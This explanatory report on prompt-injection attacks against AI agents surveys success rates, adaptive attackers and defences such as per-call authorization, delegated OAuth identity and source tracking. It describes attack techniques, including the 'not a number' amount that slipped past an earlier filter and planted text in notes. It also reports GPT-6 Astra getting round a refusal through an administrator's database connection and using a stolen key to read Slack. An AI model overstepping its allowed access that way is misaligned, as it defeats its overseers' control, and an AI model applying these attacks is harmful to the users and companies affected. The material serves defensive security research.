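The sweep measured only the middle factor. Its test software blocked the calls, and the secrets were fake. In real use, the first factor is close to 1 for a support tool that anyone can write to, but may be very small for an assistant that reads only a company's own files. The last factor is zero where software refuses the call, and near 1 where nothing checks the call's values. Mellafe Zuvic found that three common frameworks don't check them by default. Training the model lowers the middle factor, and adding the missing checks lowers the last one. Because the factors multiply, a company can reduce breaches by lowering either.

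The sweep used one author's attacks, delivered in one way and in single exchanges, and the paper gives no margin of error for the gap between cheap and expensive models. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable ones. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, but 26.3% with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may sometimes avoid being compromised because it can't carry out the attacker's task. *INFUSE* also reports a misleadingly low rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a cost limit cut its runs short.

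### Attackers who try again

The laboratories usually report success per attempt, while a real attacker can often try many times. If every attempt had the same chance *f* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Over 100 attempts, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% would become a 19% chance of at least one failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% would become a 98% chance. The improvement is still large, but a patient attacker would have a fair chance against Astra. Not every model in a generation does as well as Astra. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figure for another GPT-6 model. If the tests were the same, that model would fail nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

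Whether an attack succeeds also depends on where the model works. VentureBeat reports that in February, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

Stronger attackers can produce very different results. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write injections and tested it on 560 cases. Two earlier attack methods had scored zero against both GPT-5.6 models in the table. The first column of figures comes from OpenAI's own indirect tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

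| Model | OpenAI's tests, average success rate | Yin and colleagues, one attempt | Yin and colleagues, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The two sets of tests use different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figures are wrong. But Luna looked slightly more robust than Terra in OpenAI's tests and far less robust in the other set, so a ranking from one set of attacks may not hold for another. The attacker was not trained against the newer GPT-6 Luna, but it still succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases.

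Yin and colleagues observed a ten-attempt success rate of 45.0% for Terra, much lower than the 87% the formula predicts from a per-attempt rate of 18.3%. Because some cases break easily and others never break, the formula tends to overstate the risk from an attacker who only repeats attempts of the same quality, though it can understate the risk from one who learns.

A low success rate may therefore mean a strong model or a weak attacker. In OpenAI's own comparison, people found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84% of the same scenarios. *RAISED* (2026), a paper about a training defence, reports that an attack tool called PISmith made no progress against most of the models tested. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and calls resistance to adaptive attackers an open question. PISmith was also one of the two methods that scored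 zero in the tests by Yin and colleagues, who then used it, with better preparation, to get the results in the table.

Google DeepMind's November study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, supports the case for both training and containment. Each newer Gemini model resisted more attacks. At the full budget of 320 queries, 3.6 Flash resisted 1%, 3.7 Flash 6%, 3.8 Flash 10% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%. But Argon was also the attacker in that test. With 150 queries, Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios, while three weaker Gemini attackers never got past it. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted 1% of attacks at the full budget.

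The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model may have obeyed a request to log a blood pressure reading when it would have refused to leak a password. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. The study measures how well a model keeps to its user's instructions, and real losses would be lower. The researchers conclude that defences shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

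Training has covered some situations better than others. The paper *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacker has had less training on images and on attacks that develop over several messages. Customer service agents routinely face the second kind, and in the DUMA-Bench tests they failed much more often when a simulated customer took part.

Willison takes a position between the two camps. People sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded. Willison credits the laboratories' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. This seems right, because better training increases the effort an attack takes, which protects an ordinary mailbox far more than a payment system that a determined attacker would spend that effort on.

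Software around the model can also prevent many hijackings. With Anthropic's safeguards on, successful hijackings of the Opus 4.8 browser agent fell from 31.5% to 0.5% of attempts. The drop from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 was much smaller.

### What a model adds to an ordinary bug

Even if a missing check is the root cause, a language model can make the result worse, partly because it can have access to many functions. A form usually does one job, and a bug in it exposes only that job. According to Stack Overflow, Meta launched a Business Agent in the same week it disabled its support tool, and the agent books appointments, takes payments and connects to services such as Shopify. If that agent lacked the same check, it could send refunds to the wrong people or change a stranger's order.

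A model can also be persuaded. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. An ordinary vending machine can't receive such requests. Someone had set $0.50 as the lowest allowed price, but apparently no rule limited whose orders a customer could cancel.

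Meta's assistant was much faster than a staffed help desk, but a web form would have been as fast, so speed matters less than it first seems. The model made it possible to automate a job that had needed a person, and that removed the person who might have noticed something wrong.

Stack Overflow argues that companies never wrote down many of their permissions because they relied on the discretion of whoever stood between a request and the system. The most important change may be that an agent takes over that job without the discretion, while the software behind it stays the same.

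OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include examples with no attacker. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The normal route refused access, so Astra used an administrator's connection to create them directly in the database. In another, Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. A web form can't look for a way around a refusal, and most colleagues would have asked first. Such cases were rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks as this serious or worse, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

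Writing the permissions down helps. OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of these deliberately difficult tests, but in only 7.4% when it had a policy that said when to stop and ask the user. Astra, a newer model, had a rate of 6.8% without the policy, so the policy reduced the rate almost as much as a new generation of training did. Astra's rate with the policy was 4.3%, which is still too high for a tool that handles other people's money without further checks.

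### Evidence that would change the balance

Meta's recovery tool would be a good test of the missing-check explanation if Meta ran it with the address comparison in place and published the results. If takeovers stop while attackers keep inventing stories, the missing comparison was enough to explain the failure. If strangers get in by persuading the assistant to do something else it has the power to do, Schneier's view will look better.

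To choose between training and containment, researchers need to measure how well a model resists an attacker at least as capable as itself over hundreds of attempts. The case for training would be much stronger if that resistance kept rising with each release, in long conversations and in cheap models as well as flagships. If each new attacker undid the previous gains, as Argon partly did when it attacked itself, that would favour containment.

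The strongest evidence for identity standards would be incidents in which every company's own checks were sound and the failure happened in the handover between companies. So far, most of the best-documented cases happened inside a single company that already had the record it needed.

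## What checks outside the model work, and what do they leave open?

Ordinary software can refuse a harmful tool call, whatever led the model to propose it. The check is only as reliable as the fact it uses, and that fact must come from a source the model can't write to. In Meta's case, that source was the record of the owner's email address.

The model must not be able to change the source indirectly either. If a refund tool pays only accounts on an approved list, but the same agent has another tool that adds accounts to the list, an attacker needs the agent to make two calls instead of one. Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model output may feed into the list covers this case too. It also excludes output from a model that helped write the policy long before the conversation, and it requires the policy to stay fixed during the conversation. The rule is demanding now that many developers use models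 to write configuration files.

### Giving an agent a tool and approving each call

A shop that connects its service agent to a refund tool has decided that the agent may pay refunds, but not whether it may pay $80 to a particular account. Mellafe Zuvic calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorization.

In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer allow only certain actions and use a key with limited rights, but within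 those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that would change a mock shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. The call stood in for the output of a deceived model.

Developers can add their own checks to all three, so the audit describes default settings, not bugs. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote service, which may check more. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

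### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program that sits between the model and its tools. It puts each call through five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted value, such as the destination account, must be on its approved list.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, trusted software must supply a key that marks repeats of the same request, so that a payment system can avoid paying twice.
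5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

For a refund of amount *a* to account *k*, with approved accounts *A* and limit *c*, the central conditions are:

*k* ∈ *A* and 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *c*

The second stage blocks an $80 refund to an unapproved account, however convincing the story that led to it. ScopeGate also blocked the payout change that LangChain had run.

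ScopeGate blocked all 48 attacks in a fixed set, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and strange amounts. An earlier version let one through because it refused only amounts greater than the limit. The attack gave the amount as "not a number", a special value that computers never treat as greater than any limit. The current version instead requires the amount to fall within the allowed range.

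In a second test, another AI model, GLM-5.2, acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. Of 40 rounds, 29 produced unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls from two models.

Mellafe Zuvic limits these results to the attacks and the attacker tested, and leaves longer tests by outsiders to future work. The ten legitimate calls are the weakest evidence. If ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

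These stages don't verify that a refund is due or which customer is asking. If the shop uses one list of approved accounts for all customers, a customer could have someone else's refund paid to her own approved account. The shop could load a separate list for each conversation, but it would first need to know who the customer is.

### Carrying the user's rights

With delegated identity, a system applies the user's rights to a request instead of the agent's broader ones. Most designs build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to, for example, their calendar without giving it their password. An authorization server issues the application a token, a digital credential that other services can verify. OAuth's token exchange lets a program trade one token for another meant for the next service.

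Priya, the manager who may see eight people's salaries, could use an assistant like this:

1. She logs in through her company's usual login page, and the assistant's software receives a token that names her.
2. When she asks about salaries, the software sends that token to the authorization server and requests one for the salary database.
3. The server returns a short-lived token that names Priya as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her.
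4. The database's software verifies the token and applies Priya's rights, so even a query for everyone's salary returns eight rows.

The software holds the tokens, so a model that writes "I am the finance director" doesn't change whose rights apply.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange can also represent impersonation. The new token then looks as though Priya sent the request herself, and the database's log can't show that an assistant was involved. The same thing happens when people give an agent their password. A Japanese article in @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this in August, especially where it matters who acted, as in payments and medical records.

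Passing on all of a user's rights may still give an agent too much. NIST also warned that an agent can work across many tools much faster than a person, and may delete data nobody expected it to touch. The rights behind a call should therefore be an overlap:

rights(call) = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ rights(task)

Suppose a personnel director can edit every salary, her AI assistant can only read them, and today's task needs one department's figures. The only permission that fits all three limits is to read that department's figures. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express permissions this specific, but someone still has to decide what each task needs.

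The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules also use OAuth. A client must request a token for one particular server, so a calendar server that receives a token can't use it to open the payroll system. The July release explains how a client can request further permissions partway through a long task. According to Tabata, the client should keep the permissions it requested earlier. This avoids interrupting the work, but an agent's permissions can grow as the task goes on.

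Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Better identification can also reduce users' privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could link the agent's requests, they could learn all of this, although none of them needs to know it all.

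### What the standards don't cover

Dantuluri and Sundi's gap analysis, dated August 31, 2026, starts from the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. It then asks whether the agent could still do only what someone had delegated to it. They derived eight requirements and compared them with nine standards and related technologies, including MCP's rules:

| Requirement | Standards that provide it directly | MCP's rules |
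|---|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a person's grant | 3 of 9 | In part |
| Each handover can only narrow the rights | 2 | No |
| A stolen token is useless to the thief | 3 | In part |
| Tokens expire quickly | 5 | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | 1 | In part or no |
| Withdrawn rights stop working promptly | 0 | In part or no |
| A log that nobody can secretly alter | 0 | In part or no |
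| Software outside the model decides | 3 | In part |

"In part or no" marks three places where the paper's tables are inconsistent about MCP. The ratings are the paper's interpretation of the specifications, and it invites readers to check them.

No standard covers the whole list, and no published combination of standards gives each new holder a short-lived token that is narrower than the last, tied to that holder and checked outside the model. Dantuluri and Sundi also assessed three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none meets any of the eight requirements by default. They ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent, and inspected the code of the other two.

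They then built a program of about 160 lines, called a broker, that issues such tokens and checks every call. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked subagent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with an ordinary shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. That figure largely follows from the setup, because the job given to the subagent also averaged 1.5 actions. The broker accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also pass as the program that owned it, so its protection depends on how reliably programs prove their identity.

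Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a similar product. They haven't released the broker or tested it with a live model. Their claim that the pieces exist but nobody has assembled them is easier to trust, because people writing the standards say much the same.

### The IETF and NIST at the end of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft on how to apply existing protocols to agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It defines no new protocol. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by people involved, says the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

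By September, the IETF group that works on how programs identify themselves to one another had adopted the draft, now called AIMS. The group is working on the text, but adoption does not make it a standard. At a June meeting, a participant who supported the work, apparently on this draft, said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The participant also found it unclear how the group's own technology and OAuth would work together on authorization, which would decide whether a refund or a database query is allowed.

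A November paper, *Agent Authenticator* (2026), still lists AIMS as work in progress, along with an OAuth proposal for passing a user's identity from one service to another. The OAuth group held a series of meetings in the autumn on whether its old assumptions still fit agents. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, stresses that the group hasn't accepted everything it discusses. The IETF's San Francisco meeting left open whether an identifier should name a piece of software or one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates subagents, because ten copies of the same program may each have a different job.

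NIST is at an earlier stage. It opened its project in February with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Among other things, the centre asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper received more than 600 responses.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles from NIST. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, with minimal and temporary access that its operator can revoke. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle.

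In mid-November, NCCoE was still requesting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which listed no project description. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) A practice guide with worked examples is due at the end of the project.

In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidance on protecting tokens from theft and forgery. It applies to login systems in general, and companies can use it now.

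Governments face the same gap. In November, a World Bank specialist rated how well public systems support the checks a service should make before it lets an agent act. The ratings, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, were strong for identifying the person who approves an action, partial for establishing whom the agent represents, and "to be built" for confirming that the agent may take a specific action.

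### Tracking where a value came from

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories behind every tool call, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content that prompted the call came from. Delegated identity covers only the first. In the OMNI-LEAK experiment, planted text took effect only when an employee with full access used the system, so the query ran with an authorized person's rights and still served the attacker.

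Information-flow designs track where data came from and limit how it can be used. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, bases the agent's plan only on the user's request and holds the agent to it, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. It also tags data to limit what later steps may do with it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a report. If an attacker has planted a line in the notes that says to delete the calendar, it can't add that step to the plan. A planted line could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the system has to check the address's tag before sending the report there. FIDES, also from 2025, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and ordinary software enforces rules about which labels may influence which actions.

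AgentCap combines source tracking with per-call authorization. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built it on capabilities, the references that Hardy had recommended for cases like Tymshare's because they carry the right to use what they name. It handles a payment like this:

1. The model proposes the payment and states a purpose.
2. A policy program checks the tool, the purpose, any required earlier steps and the source of protected values such as the recipient.
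3. If every check succeeds, the program signs a token for that action. In the sample banking policy, the token covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.
4. A second program verifies the token and passes the call to the payment tool.

The source check accepts a recipient only if trusted material supports it, such as the user's request or a field the application fills in. An account number that appears only in a planted transaction record fails the check, even though the tool and the purpose are permitted.

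An agent can hand part of its authority to another agent, but the new token can't exceed the old one. With primes marking the new token:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

With each handover, the action *a* and the resource *r* stay the same, the number of calls *b* can't increase, the expiry time *e* can't get later, and the number of further handovers *d* must fall. MCP's rules don't include this narrowing.

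Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated attacks, with 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent. The first figure in each pair is without AgentCap and the second is with it:

| Collection and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Drop in tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% | 3.1 points |
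| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The protection is large in every row. The losses in the last column are less certain, because the researchers ran each condition once on only 97 attack-free tasks in AgentDojo and 51 in InjecAgent. A drop of 3.1 points in AgentDojo is about three tasks.

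The policies could be incomplete even where no attack succeeded. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used values the policy had left unprotected, or arrived through fields nobody had labelled. GPT-5.4 ran under the same kind of policy with the same gaps, but no attack succeeded through them. The tests also used the collections' standard attacks, which weren't designed to get around AgentCap. Other attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the model told the user, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

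The source check will also block some legitimate requests. If a user says "pay the attached invoice", the supplier's account number may appear only in the invoice, which is untrusted. AgentCap would have to refuse the payment unless trusted material, such as the company's supplier records, contained the same number. Most companies would want this check for a large payment, but it adds work whenever they take on a new supplier.

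One of AgentCap's extra safeguards could itself become a target. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after a refused call and then recovers slowly:

after a refusal: *t*′ = 0.7*t*  after a normal action: *t*′ = *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*)

One refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.56, and the sample banking policy requires 0.8 to send money. By these formulas, the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone again. An outsider could therefore interrupt an agent's payments by planting text that provokes a single refused call. Usefulness under attack barely changed on AgentDojo, so such interruptions may matter little for short tasks, but they could matter for an agent that runs all day.

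### Somebody has to write the policy

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, and finalized them before the tests. A company can't read its users' requests in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well.

Progent, an earlier system, has the agent's own model write policies for each task. In the AgentDojo comparison with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without an attack and 59.6% under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Model-written policies would also break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may come from a model.

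People can also make mistakes when they write policies. AgentCap includes a program that analyses a policy before use. In a customer service policy, it found that the rules for deleting a customer contradicted each other, so nobody could do it. It also examines pairs of permissions that might be dangerous together. A policy with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for the 8 permissions in that policy, 55 for the 11 in the banking policy and 4,950 for a company with 100. Software can list the pairs, but somebody has to decide which ones to forbid.

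Asking a person to approve each action removes the need to write rules in advance, but people soon stop reading the requests. @IT reports that NIST compares this to the fatigue caused by constant login prompts. NIST describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand, and the software stops the agent if it leaves the plan. The plan is also a policy, but it covers only one task, so it may be easier to get right.

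### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Per-call authorization examines one call at a time. Suppose a shop caps each refund at $100, and 200 people who are working together each claim $100 for a parcel that did arrive. Every call can pass ScopeGate, and the shop loses $20,000. It could also limit the running total:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*

The limit *B* would stop the fraud partway through, but it would also refuse honest customers on a day when a warehouse fire ruined hundreds of orders.

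The harm can also come from combining different tools. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records without making a forbidden call. AgentCap lets a policy forbid an agent from holding both permissions at once. The same rule would stop the agent from emailing a customer her own records, so the company would need a tool that sends records only to the address on file.

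A permitted call may also give the agent a new resource. For example, an agent with permission to search a shared drive may receive a link to a folder that the policy doesn't mention. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* identifies whether the agent may use that folder as a separate decision, because rules about who may make a call don't cover what the call returns.

Surapani and colleagues find two main unresolved gaps, in limits on combined actions and in enforcement while the agent runs. Limits on combined actions are harder to apply when several companies are involved, because each may keep within its own limit without knowing what the others have allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach".

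### Genuine credentials and false content

A genuine credential is little evidence that the accompanying content is true. Cline's unauthorized release reached npm with a valid token, and in the delegation experiment, genuine name labels slightly increased the harm because the danger had another source.

The credential may not even show who sent the request. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to make tokens for US government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

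Source labels have the same limit. A company may mark its own product database as trusted, but an employee may have mistyped a price or copied a supplier's false claim into it. AgentCap would accept the value because it came from an approved source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it can't compensate for a source that someone trusted by mistake. An independent record would help, such as a delivery company's scan when a customer says a parcel never came, but many claims have no such record.

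### Checks for the three kinds of tool

Each check below uses a record that the model must not be able to change:

| Tool | Claim it acts on | Record that could check the claim | Check outside the model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | This package is the right one | The company's list of approved packages | The package manager installs only listed packages | Someone must review each package, and a later version may be malicious |
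| Customer service agent, account recovery | I own this account | Contact details the owner gave earlier | The service sends codes only to those contacts | Owners who have lost their old contacts, and thieves who control them |
| Customer service agent, refund | I am due this refund | Order, payment and delivery records | The refund tool pays only the original payment method, up to the price paid | False stories about the goods, and many small refunds |
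| Database assistant | I may see this data | The database's permissions for the person asking | The database applies that person's rights to the query | Planted text that waits for someone with wider rights, and permitted answers that reveal more when combined |
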